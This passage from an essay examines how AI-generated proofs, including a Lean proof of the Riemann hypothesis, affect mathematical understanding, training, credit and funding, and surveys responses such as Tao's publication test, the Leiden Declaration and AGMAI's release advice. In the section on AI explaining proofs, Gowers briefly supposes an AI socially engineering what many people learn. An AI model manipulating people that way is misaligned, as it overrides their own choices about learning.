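Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University doesn't share that desire, or at least doesn't think mathematics should depend on it. When a correspondent told him that the point of mathematics was to extend human understanding, Zeilberger called this "absolutely wrong" in *Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 72 and the Author's Response*. He said the point was to advance knowledge, "by humans but especially by computers". He would presumably say the work on the Riemann hypothesis was finished once the kernels accepted the proof. He allowed that computers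 still needed humans as coaches, which is roughly the role Alpöge says he played.

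## What is lost, or gained, if proofs outrun understanding

Even someone who agrees with Zeilberger that the point of mathematics is to advance knowledge might worry about unexplained proofs if those proofs could slow later progress. Something like this happened in the 1970s, when one mathematician proved theorems faster than his colleagues could absorb them.

### How foliation theory emptied out

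A foliation fills a space with thin layers that fit together smoothly. William Thurston described it as a space made of striped fabric, with infinitely thin stripes and no gaps between them. On a surface, the layers are curves. Circles can cover the surface of a doughnut this way, but no set of curves can do the same for the surface of a ball. The lines of latitude on a globe, for example, shrink to points at the poles.

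You can tell whether a finite surface without an edge has a foliation by dividing it into patches and calculating corners − edges + patches. It has one only if the result is 0. A cube, which is a ball with corners, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A doughnut divided into a 3 × 3 grid gives 9 − 18 + 9 = 0. In 1976 Thurston published a proof that a similar calculation works in any number of dimensions, for layers with one dimension fewer than the space.

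By then Thurston had solved all the major open problems about foliations in four or five years, according to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019). France had been the world centre of the subject, with an active group at Orsay, near Paris. That group eventually disappeared, and the field stagnated.

Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, recalled a "dramatic evacuation" of foliation theory within a couple of years. Mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was cleaning the subject out, and people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He insisted that plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed background that many readers lacked and contained cryptic remarks, such as that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He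 also blamed his belief that people wanted answers, when they wanted "personal understanding" and some theorems of their own to take credit for.

When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, Thurston tried to share how he actually thought. He gave many talks and sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many groups ran seminars on the notes, though readers told him a single passage could take three weeks to work out.

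Thurston was describing his own career about 20 years later, in an essay replying to Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticized him for announcing results without complete proofs. His account, in which conventional papers drove mathematicians out of one field and informal notes drew them into another, supported his case. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos confirm the decline of the first field, but they attribute the end of the Orsay group to Thurston's solving the problems rather than to how he wrote. They also quote his essay, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

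Their history suggests that some people may also have left foliations because they found Thurston's new work on surfaces more exciting. In 1976 and 1977, mathematicians at Orsay ran a seminar on that work. They turned the seminar into a book, and several students later wrote theses that drew on it.

Thurston's arrival did not always empty a field. In 1975 he and a colleague proved a recent French theorem in contact geometry, a neighbouring subject, in less than a page. Contact geometry is still very active in France, perhaps because so much about higher dimensions remained unknown. Thurston was right that foliations were not exhausted either, since Meigniez has recently revisited his ideas and found unexpected new results.

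The comparison between AI and Thurston's work on foliations is strongest on credit for solving problems. Noga Alon gave up on Erdős problems because he saw no point in solving them anymore, much as students saw no point in studying foliations. The comparison is weaker on the difficulty of Thurston's papers, because a student today could ask a language model what a helical wobble is. AI could be worse in one respect, because people who left foliations could move to another field, while a model that solves problems in every field would leave mathematicians with no obvious field to move to.

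A solution can also give other people more to do. Cohn tried for years to solve a sphere-packing problem before Maryna Viazovska did, which won her a Fields Medal. He was glad she solved it, because her solution opened up many lines of work he could contribute to.

### A literature without a community

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. Gowers worries that AI could have a similar effect if people no longer felt like spending years becoming experts. After a decade or two, there might be far more mathematics on paper and no community that understood it. He says that parts of mathematics are already in this state, but he doesn't name one in case somebody still loves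 it.

Gowers's deadline of a decade or two seems too soon for most large fields to vanish. Suppose a field has 350 experts with 35-year careers, so that ten retire every year. If nobody new joins, 250 will be left after ten years and 150 after twenty. If the field recruits half as many people as before, it will still have 250 after twenty years. A speciality with only seven experts would be down to three after twenty years if nobody joined, and AI might have multiplied the literature they had to look after.

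Whether people enter mathematics depends partly on how they learn to do research. Supervisors often start a student on a fairly gentle problem. In May, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took under two hours to find a result that Gowers judged to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", a remark quoted in *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). Gowers pointed out that if models can solve the gentle problems, a beginner has to prove something a model can't, not just something nobody has proved yet.

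Students lose training as well as an easy first paper. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how doctoral students learn to sense when an approach is promising by spending years on the details of technical arguments. Cohn argues that no tutor, book or video can replace this work, because people have to explore ideas for themselves to understand them deeply.

The best reply is that students can learn from problems that have already been solved. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, a guide for graduate students, notes that nobody took software that solves integrals as a reason to stop teaching integration. A student could struggle with a problem that a model has already solved, just as students have always struggled with textbook exercises. But if a model solves a student's thesis problem in the fourth year, the student may have learned a great deal and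 still have nothing new to submit.

AI can also help students learn. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether its methods were relevant to his work. Now AI directs him to the parts he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. But Neckrasov starts with a picture of the whole project and wants AI to work on his ideas. A beginner who cannot yet form such a picture may not benefit in the same way.

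### Whether answers are useful without reasons

Programmers take on "technical debt" when they write code that works now but will need cleaning up later. Cohn borrowed the term for the title of his essay on AI-generated mathematics. He finds that AI solutions are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculations, even when they contain important new ideas. Going through one can be exceptionally unpleasant, and whoever does it gets little credit.

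He also thinks understanding and usefulness are "inseparable", because people who lack understanding tend to ask the wrong question. A mathematician who answers that question without discussing what those people are trying to do probably won't give them what they need.

Cohn's example of work that has had too little impact is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which other mathematicians have been unable to understand fully. But many also doubt that the proof is correct. A certificate from Lean would remove that doubt and let them use the conjecture without understanding why it is true.

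The conjecture is, roughly, that when a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. In a strong version, c is always less than the square of this product. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, and 32 is well below 30², which is 900.

Suppose that Lean certified the strong version with a proof nobody could follow. Anyone could then use it to prove most of Fermat's Last Theorem. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, with no common factor, the primes that divide the three terms are the ones that divide x, y and z. Their product is at most xyz, which is less than z³. So the strong version gives

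zⁿ < (z³)² = z⁶,

and n must be less than 6. Mathematicians had already dealt with n = 3, 4 and 5 by 1825. Group theorists use the classification of finite simple groups in much the same way, and number theorists can now do this with the Riemann hypothesis.

But prime numbers also provide an example that supports Cohn. To test whether a large number n is prime, a computer can choose a smaller number a and divide aⁿ⁻¹ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes this test for a = 2 but fails for a = 3, where the remainder is 56. Gary Miller devised a stricter version of the test in the 1970s. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every number that isn't prime fails Miller's test for some a up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means trying at most about 106,000 values.

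Alpöge's proof makes this guarantee unconditional, but programmers seldom need it, because they can choose the values at random. A number that isn't prime passes Miller's test for at most a quarter of the values, so the chance that it passes for 40 random choices is less than one in 10²⁴. Someone who only asked whether the Riemann hypothesis was true would have missed the more useful idea of testing random values.

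Cohn goes too far in calling understanding and usefulness inseparable, because people who already know what they want from a theorem can use it without understanding its proof. His claim is more plausible for uses that nobody has thought of yet, since people usually find those by understanding why something works.

How much understanding is missing depends on the proof. *Mathematics and AI* (2026) complains that AI is solving major problems without adding any understanding, and gives the Jacobian counterexample as a key case. That was fair on the day Alpöge posted the three formulas, but within four days Tao and Speyer had both explained them, and mathematicians now understand most of what was missing. They will take much longer to understand the Riemann proof.

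### Litt's library

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks mathematicians could benefit greatly from an abundance of proofs. He imagines a library containing a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. Mathematicians would have nothing new to prove there, but Litt thinks they would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, because his job is already to try to understand things.

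In Litt's library, guides offer a good explanation of every proof, so the only limit on understanding is how fast people can learn. The Riemann proof, which arrived as code without comments, is more like a book in a library with no guides. Litt knows that today's AI falls short of his picture. He said that the models in First Proof's first round had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". In September, *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026) still described models as weak at intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

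Visitors would also need to know what to ask. Litt would first ask about the Riemann hypothesis and a conjecture about differential equations that has long obsessed him, but he can ask about the second only because he spent years learning the subject. If Gowers is right and people stop becoming experts, the library could be full of answers that no visitor knows how to ask for.

Yu Deng predicts that people will keep supplying the theories while AI handles the technical details, which would leave people new mathematics to create. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar prediction in a 2014 book, which Understanding AI quotes. He wrote that people no longer regard a calculation as mathematics once a laptop can do it. If machines take over today's research, he wrote, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'"

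The Riemann proof gives Deng only partial support. Alpöge supplied the starting idea, but he credited Claude with the long chain of theta lifts, which is hard to dismiss as a technical detail. However, Claude built the chain from theories people had developed over decades, and nobody has yet found a new theory in the proof.

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University thinks the discussion is too narrow. He objects to the idea that "AI for mathematics" means asking a language model to prove theorems and then looking for whatever is left for people to do. He would include proof assistants and their libraries, programs that search huge numbers of cases, and neural networks that detect patterns in mathematical data or find unusual objects. Companies have spent far more on proving theorems, so nobody knows how much these other methods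 could reveal. With such tools, AI could give mathematicians new things to understand as well as settle their old questions.

Avigad also expects mathematical ideas to stay useful to machines, because good concepts and notation have always reduced the work that reasoning takes. A language model could multiply two large numbers by spelling out every digit it carries in words, but this is very inefficient.

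He points out that mathematicians have feared for their subject before. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel was so disgusted by Serge Lang's abstract style that he compared Lang to a pig in a beautiful garden. Siegel feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century, but it survived and abstraction became normal. But Lang wrote for other mathematicians, who could learn his methods and argue with him, so Siegel's mistake is only weak evidence that today's fears are exaggerated.

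### If AI becomes better at explaining too

Jacob Tsimerman thinks people like Deng are repeating an old mistake. He told Understanding AI that they first said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could win contests but would never do research. He expects AI to learn to build theories too, and he takes seriously the possibility that it will become better than people at every mathematical task, including explaining. He acted on his forecast by deciding to join OpenAI's safety team, which he announced at the press conference for new prize winners in Philadelphia.

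*Math after AI* (2026) agrees with him that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, was more cautious in the summer, when he thought the evidence was consistent both with AI developing truly novel mathematics and with its reaching a ceiling. Since then, the Riemann proof has strengthened Tsimerman's case about solving problems. His case about explaining is still unproven, since First Proof's referees found the exposition generally weak as late as October.

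If Tsimerman is also right about AI's ability to explain proofs, the gap Tao describes between proof and understanding could largely close. The profession might still disappear, because people would no longer need mathematicians to find proofs or explain them.

Gowers suggests that mathematicians of the future might choose the best parts of a vast body of AI results and write books about them, but then asks why "ChatGPT 8.2" couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader instead. Everyone could then understand some mathematics, but they might all understand different parts and have nobody to discuss them with. An AI could deliberately teach many people the same topics, though Gowers notes that a system capable of that much social engineering would raise its own safety issues.

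Aougab considers the question irrelevant. He says AI by definition can't be better than humans at "human beings talking to one another", which he regards as an essential part of mathematics. He is right that a machine can't take a person's place in those conversations, but people could still choose to have fewer of them. He admits that many young mathematicians find MathOverflow so intimidating that they would rather ask ChatGPT.

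### Whether people will want to learn

Avigad finds that mathematicians seem less worried about losing their jobs than about losing the experience of being absorbed in a problem. It is hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. Gowers has twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve a problem he liked and had thought hard about, both times at the first attempt. He compared it to having the rug pulled out from under his feet, but he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved. He says he has often had similar feelings when another mathematician solved a problem before him.

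Other mathematicians would gladly accept proofs they can't understand. Before Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Yang-Hui He said he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" (Physics World, 2026).

All these people learned mathematics before AI was good at it, so their feelings are weak evidence of whether an 18-year-old would start studying it now. Someone who already knows what it is like to understand a difficult theorem may want more of that, even if a machine can provide the answers. A student who has always had the answers might never discover that experience, or might discover it sooner with a good AI tutor. Nobody has the evidence to settle this yet, because the models that can do research are too new.

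In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), Po-Shen Loh, also of Carnegie Mellon, gives a reason to learn that doesn't depend on enjoyment. He starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish, and observes that no intelligent species has ever let a much less capable one make decisions about its future. He concludes that people can't safely let AI take the lead in mathematics or any other field. If an industry accepts the axiom, he argues, AI will create more necessary jobs there than people can fill, and the shortage will eventually force AI to advance more slowly.

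Loh's argument for keeping human experts is stronger than his forecast about jobs. If nobody understands a field, nobody can judge what AI does in it. But a company that rejects his axiom could continue without the experts, and a shortage of them would slow it down only if it had to wait for them. His argument also doesn't show how many mathematicians people need, or whether those mathematicians have to understand every major proof.

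### Who will pay

Gowers concedes that enjoyment is a poor argument for public money. He would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for 40 years, but he finds it hard to ask everyone else to wait longer for mathematics so that a tiny fraction of the population can enjoy the struggle. Loh discusses objections from the economists Tyler Cowen and Joshua Gans, who are less sympathetic. Gans described the mathematicians' complaints as "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field".

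Avigad thinks mathematics owes much of its standing to the help it gives scientists and engineers. If they ask an AI instead of using mathematics to understand their own work, he expects the subject to lose much of its legitimacy. He considers this the real sense in which AI could replace mathematicians. His view also adds a financial point to Cohn's argument, because it is easier for mathematicians to ask for money to explain a proof if the explanation helps people outside mathematics.

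Two people at the Philadelphia congress pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A government could make that decision without waiting to see whether AI ever learns to explain its proofs well, as long as officials believe the purpose of the funding is to solve problems.

Litt's library is little use to people who can't spend years in it. Aougab is frustrated that senior mathematicians can calmly imagine the end of their profession while giving so little thought to students. He could accept that end himself if something like a universal basic income gave people time to think about mathematics, but he fears that even fewer people will have that time than do today.

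## What mathematicians and AI companies propose to do

Mathematicians decide what their journals publish and whom their departments hire, and most of the proposals they made in 2026 would use those powers to get more proofs explained. Other proposals are aimed at the AI companies, which mathematicians can only try to persuade.

### Tao's test for publication

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This would reduce the work in the stages after verification. An author who expects questions has to find the main idea before the paper reaches a referee, so some of the work of explaining would move from readers back to the author.

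A result released only as Lean code fails the test unless its authors understand the proof. On 20 November, Alpöge could have given a good talk on his starting idea for the Riemann hypothesis, but he would have struggled with questions about the later steps, where he was paraphrasing Claude. Jack Thorne's lecture in Cambridge eleven days later wouldn't have counted, because Thorne is not an author. The test seems too strict. If a specialist can explain a machine's proof better than the person who prompted it, a journal could invite the specialist to become a co-author, or publish the explanation as a separate paper.

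The test could also delay results that are true and useful. How much depends on what Tao means by "published", which he doesn't define. If he means published in journals, the delay would do little harm, because mathematicians could start using the Riemann hypothesis as soon as they trusted the certificate. If he means any public release, the test might have slowed efforts to understand the proof, because Rubinstein and Naskręcki could explain parts of it only once they had the code. But Anthropic's staff produced a far shorter version in five days, so a week's delay would have given everyone a better text to start from.

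Authors could use AI to prepare for the talk by having it write the slides and suggest answers to likely questions. This is harmless if the author can then answer questthat nobody rehearsed, because the AI has taught the author the material. The danger is that the audience asks only easy questions. If ten specialists each spent an hour on every one of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, they would need 3,720 hours in total. That is a little under two years of work for one person, compared with about 14 years for studying every problem closely.

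A harder objection is that results no longer need journals to spread. Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X, and within days other mathematicians were building on it. Tao himself has said that AI companies usually don't try to get their AI-generated papers through peer review (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). His test would therefore affect academics, who need publications for their careers, much more than the companies that release the most unexplained proofs.

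### The Leiden Declaration

Tao recommends starting from the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands that about 60 people from ten countries attended. A smaller working group convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then spent eight months writing it. Of its twenty-three recommendations, eleven are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organizations and funders, and four for policymakers.

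Several of the recommendations for individuals bear on Tao's warning:

- **Disclosure.** Papers should have a section listing the language models, proof assistants and other software that the authors used.
- **Help for reviewers.** Authors should give precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.
- **Attribution.** Because AI tools are bad at crediting ideas, authors should make an effort to find the sources themselves, and admit it in the paper if they can't.
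- **Human authorship.** Credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems.

Disclosure can help a referee see which parts of a proof no person may have thought hard about, though it doesn't explain the proof. Formal proofs can help a great deal with verification. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes, as 11 is 3 + 3 + 5. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof settled the matter on 10 November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If authors supplied such proofs themselves, referees could spend their time judging whether a paper is clear and important. But formal proofs are getting easier to produce, so journals might simply receive more papers that are certainly correct.

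Attribution helps readers digest a proof. A reader who learns that a long lemma is really Mertens's theorem can skip it and look for the new idea. Human authorship matters for Tao's test because the test assumes there is a person who could give the talk.

In the recommendation closest to Tao's warning, the Leiden working group suggests that organizations setting policies on automated results might require a human description of the central arguments. This would be easier to enforce than a talk, but also easier to satisfy with a text that an AI wrote and a person signed. The group acknowledges that its standards could slow things down, and asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

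These proposals are voluntary. The working group concedes that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It calls on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else, but that gives it little influence over a company that no longer needs collaborators.

### Disclosure and credit in practice

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration by then, but the two leading companies were not following its rule on authorship. OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, so neither byline names a person whom readers could invite to a seminar.

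The figure of one half covers only papers that include an AI statement. The other papers include some whose authors used no AI and presumably some whose authors used it without saying so. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes a small study of the same question. He checked every new arXiv submission in two fields over five days in September for an AI statement, and set out to contact some authors about their responsibility to report their methods. Even this can't detect AI use that an author is determined to hide. Tao thinks covert use should be avoided "at all costs", and he worries that authors will choose it because they fear criticism from colleagues.

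A disclosure can also be too vague to help. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed ones. He names the model he used for the essay and lists its tasks, such as finding legal precedents and recalling words when he knew only the definition. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) also wants authors to say what the tools did, but would normally leave out the product's name. The tasks matter more to a referee, who can learn from "AI repaired the proof of Lemma 4" where to read carefully, whichever model was used.

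Guo proposes a more radical rule for credit, which would subtract everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would keep credit for contributions such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or making a decisive observation. They would have less reason to hide their use of AI, since doing the same work by hand would earn no extra credit. But the value of a paper would depend on its date. A lemma that deserved credit in May might deserve none in September, after a new model came out. The rule could also discourage authors from explaining proofs once AI became good at it, although writing an explanation is one way people come to understand a proof.

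Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. The summit brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry on 22 and 23 October. They want departments to value the expertise that people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI has produced overlapping work. This is kinder to a student who sees a model solve their thesis problem in the fourth year. It also fits better with the aim of having people who understand mathematics, because the student keeps that understanding even when a model solves the same problem.

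### The medallists' statement

On 11 September, shortly after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao also posted on his blog. They complain that AI companies are pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. They compare famous problems to "landmarks and lighthouses", which show how far understanding has come. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new methods. Mathematicians would then study and simplify those methods until they could teach them to students, but a company that wants only the solution can stop once it has solved the problem.

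The medallists also object that companies often announce solutions in a rush, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They warn that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to look after them.

In their statement, the medallists ask companies, mathematicians and society to address these issues urgently, but they make no specific demands, and a company could agree with all of it without changing its next release. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult other mathematicians as widely as the Leiden group had.

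OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that the members receive no pay and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The group can give advice but has no power over any company's decisions.

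On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, which gave the advisory group its first task. The company had begun training the model only on 28 August.

### Advice for proofs that nobody understands

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Since companies are doing this anyway, the group sets out two procedures.

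If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply. The mathematician posts a preprint, submits it to a journal and gives talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should still release it as soon as possible, but then has further duties. It should:

- search the literature and cite earlier sources, even for ideas that its model found independently
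- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- provide a formal proof as far as possible
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the result

For proofs that already exist, AGMAI's rule is better than Tao's. Nobody can digest a proof that a company withholds, and AGMAI's rule makes whoever produced the proof pay for that work. The group also wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide how to spend the money, so that companies don't choose which of their own results people study. The proposal's weakness is that money can't quickly buy the scarcest resource, the attention of the few specialists who could follow a given proof. It could pay for their teaching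 leave, or for students who might become specialists, but both take time.

OpenAI made its big October release one week later. The company said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and in part it had. Quanta Magazine estimated that about a third of the results came with formal proofs, and outsiders could learn that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. But OpenAI had used an internal model, and it supplied prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has long worked on one of the problems, found the relevant papers full of incomprehensible constructions, vague steps and baffling citations, according to *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI，呼吁数学家停止合作* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

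The next day, a group of mathematicians published the sharpest reply, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post, and some news reports then attributed the call for a boycott to him.

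A boycott would probably have been more effective a year earlier. Faisal reports Tao as saying that companies needed academics until then to choose problems and check answers, but can now work "completely internally". Mathematicians still have some influence, because a company that wants its proofs to matter needs people to read them. But refusing to read them would leave even more proofs unexplained, which is what the boycott's supporters worry about.

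Other mathematicians were less hostile. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told 吕's readers that AI could help people explore problems that were once out of reach, but that companies should publish in a way that lets others check and understand the results. AGMAI had told the companies much the same. András Juhász of Oxford went further in *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits he fears for his job, but argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, not keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". Tao could agree with that, but they might still disagree about whether the ability survives if people no longer have unsolved problems to practise on.

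The companies' later releases haven't steadily improved. In November, Alpöge released the Riemann proof as Lean code with only a four-page note. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released its five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which its researchers had checked and helped to edit. The second release shows that a company can come close to AGMAI's standard when the proof is short, but neither company has yet done so for long proofs or for hundreds of proofs at once.

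### Rewards for explaining

Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and canonicalization. He refers to the mathematician David Bessis, who in April described the current system as a "theorem economy", in which people build their careers on theorems and everything else is close to worthless.

Bessis knows this from experience, because he never wrote down what he considers his best theorem. He announced it on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that somebody younger would work out the details, and later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. He thinks this low regard for exposition is old, and quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy: "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds."

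Bessis argues that the system worked anyway for a long time because a hard problem usually required a new concept, so a proof was good evidence that its author had found one. AI weakens that evidence, since a model trained on nearly all of the literature can sometimes solve a problem by connecting results that other people published separately. He expects that many such connections remain to be found. Credit for those theorems would go to the machine rather than to the people whose ideas it combined.

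Bessis wanted mathematicians to explain to the public, before an AI solved a famous problem, that theorems were never the real product. He imagined a lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, after which any objection from mathematicians would make them look like sore losers. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but it took only seven months, and the proof was eight times as long.

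Bessis also proposed a scale for mathematical ability, like the levels for self-driving cars. A company whose model solved every problem in a First Proof batch might then have to announce that it had reached level 3 out of 10, with the higher levels reserved for things like creating concepts. This could make headlines more accurate, but only if companies used the scale and mathematicians agreed on what the levels mean. Bessis accepts that the mathematicians' judgements would be subjective.

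Participants in the Harvard summit say that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution, and that hiring committees should treat it as one. They suggest that applicants might submit explanatory videos or a statement about communication, and that departments could even accept research statements without future plans, at least for now.

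The most useful proposal may be a small change to citations. Harvard CMSA recommends that a paper using a result cite whichever source will help the reader most, even if it isn't the first proof. A paper that uses the Jacobian counterexample could then cite Gao's explanation as well as, or instead of, Alpöge's post. Departments already look at citations, so people who write explanations would benefit without the need for a new prize.

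All these rewards have the weakness Tao found in counting theorems. If departments count expositions, they will get more of them, and AI can produce hundreds. A committee would have to judge whether an explanation had helped anyone, which is harder than checking whether a theorem is new. The summit's participants admit that the changes may add to faculty workloads for a while.

Tao suggests journals could use AI to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, much as they already screen for plagiarism. This would save referees time on the worst submissions, but a polished paper that hides its hardest step might easily pass the screening. Tao doesn't think such filters can replace human referees.

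He also lists some new places to publish. *Mathematical Discourse* is a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. It nearly makes his test a form of publication, though viewers of a recording can't interrupt with questions. Palomar is a registry of formalized proofs. A registry can record who proved something and when, leaving journals free to concentrate on papers that explain the proofs. If nobody writes those papers, the registry will hold proofs that no one understands.

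### Big Math

On 27 November, a week after the Riemann proof, Tao said on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that AI companies now treat their models' proofs as a by-product of training. "They're sitting on this pile of toxic waste," he said, and they do "some minimal cleanup". He said they follow the advisory groups' recommendations "a little bit". The comparison is harsher than anything in his essay, but Faisal reports that Tao is still positive about AI in general and called it a wonderful tool.

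The toxic waste metaphor fits a pile of unread proofs better than it fits a single proof. Somebody has to deal with the pile, and the producer would rather not pay for that, which is the problem AGMAI's funding proposal addresses. But people don't usually want toxic waste even after treatment, whereas a digested proof can be very valuable.

Tao proposes what he calls "Big Math", after the large collaborations of "Big Science". Teams of people and AI systems would work on thousands of related problems at once instead of one at a time. He thinks postdocs and even doctoral students could lead ambitious projects, because AI helps people get into a complicated subject quickly. The people on each team would be responsible for understanding the work as well as producing it.

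Mathematicians tried this kind of collaboration before language models existed. In January 2009 Gowers invited anybody with something to say about a problem to contribute to an online discussion, which he named the Polymath Project. Tao joined and, according to Quanta Magazine, pointed out that such a project needs a problem that splits into simpler parts people can work on in parallel. At the time, participants had to check one another's contributions, but Lean can now check a lemma from a stranger or an AI model, and AI can supply skills the team lacks.

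In remarks reported by The Decoder, Tao said the amount of automation a team can productively use "before it becomes slop" is roughly proportional to how strict its verification is. This is a good rule for correctness, but a team that also wants to understand its proofs would need an equally strict check, which Lean doesn't provide, on whether its members can explain what they have accepted.

In a large team, a hundred people could easily each understand one lemma without anyone understanding the whole theorem. Harvard CMSA suggests naming each person's role, as laboratory scientists do, with separate credit for tasks such as analysis, validation and writing. When a paper doesn't separate the roles, its authors should understand it in detail between them. There still might not be anyone who understands the whole proof, so a team might also name the person who will give the talk Tao asks for.

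Big Math would also have to compete with AI companies. A public list of thousands of unsolved subproblems would help guide students, but it would also give targets to anyone with a powerful model. Tao described to *Hard Fork* what he called strange coincidences, in which researchers upload their work to a chatbot and a company announces a month later that it has solved the same problem. He stressed that nobody has proved any wrongdoing. The Leiden working group wants governments to fund public computing, and it wants research laboratories that are independent of industry. Without access to either, a team may have to show its unfinished ideas to a company working on the same problem.
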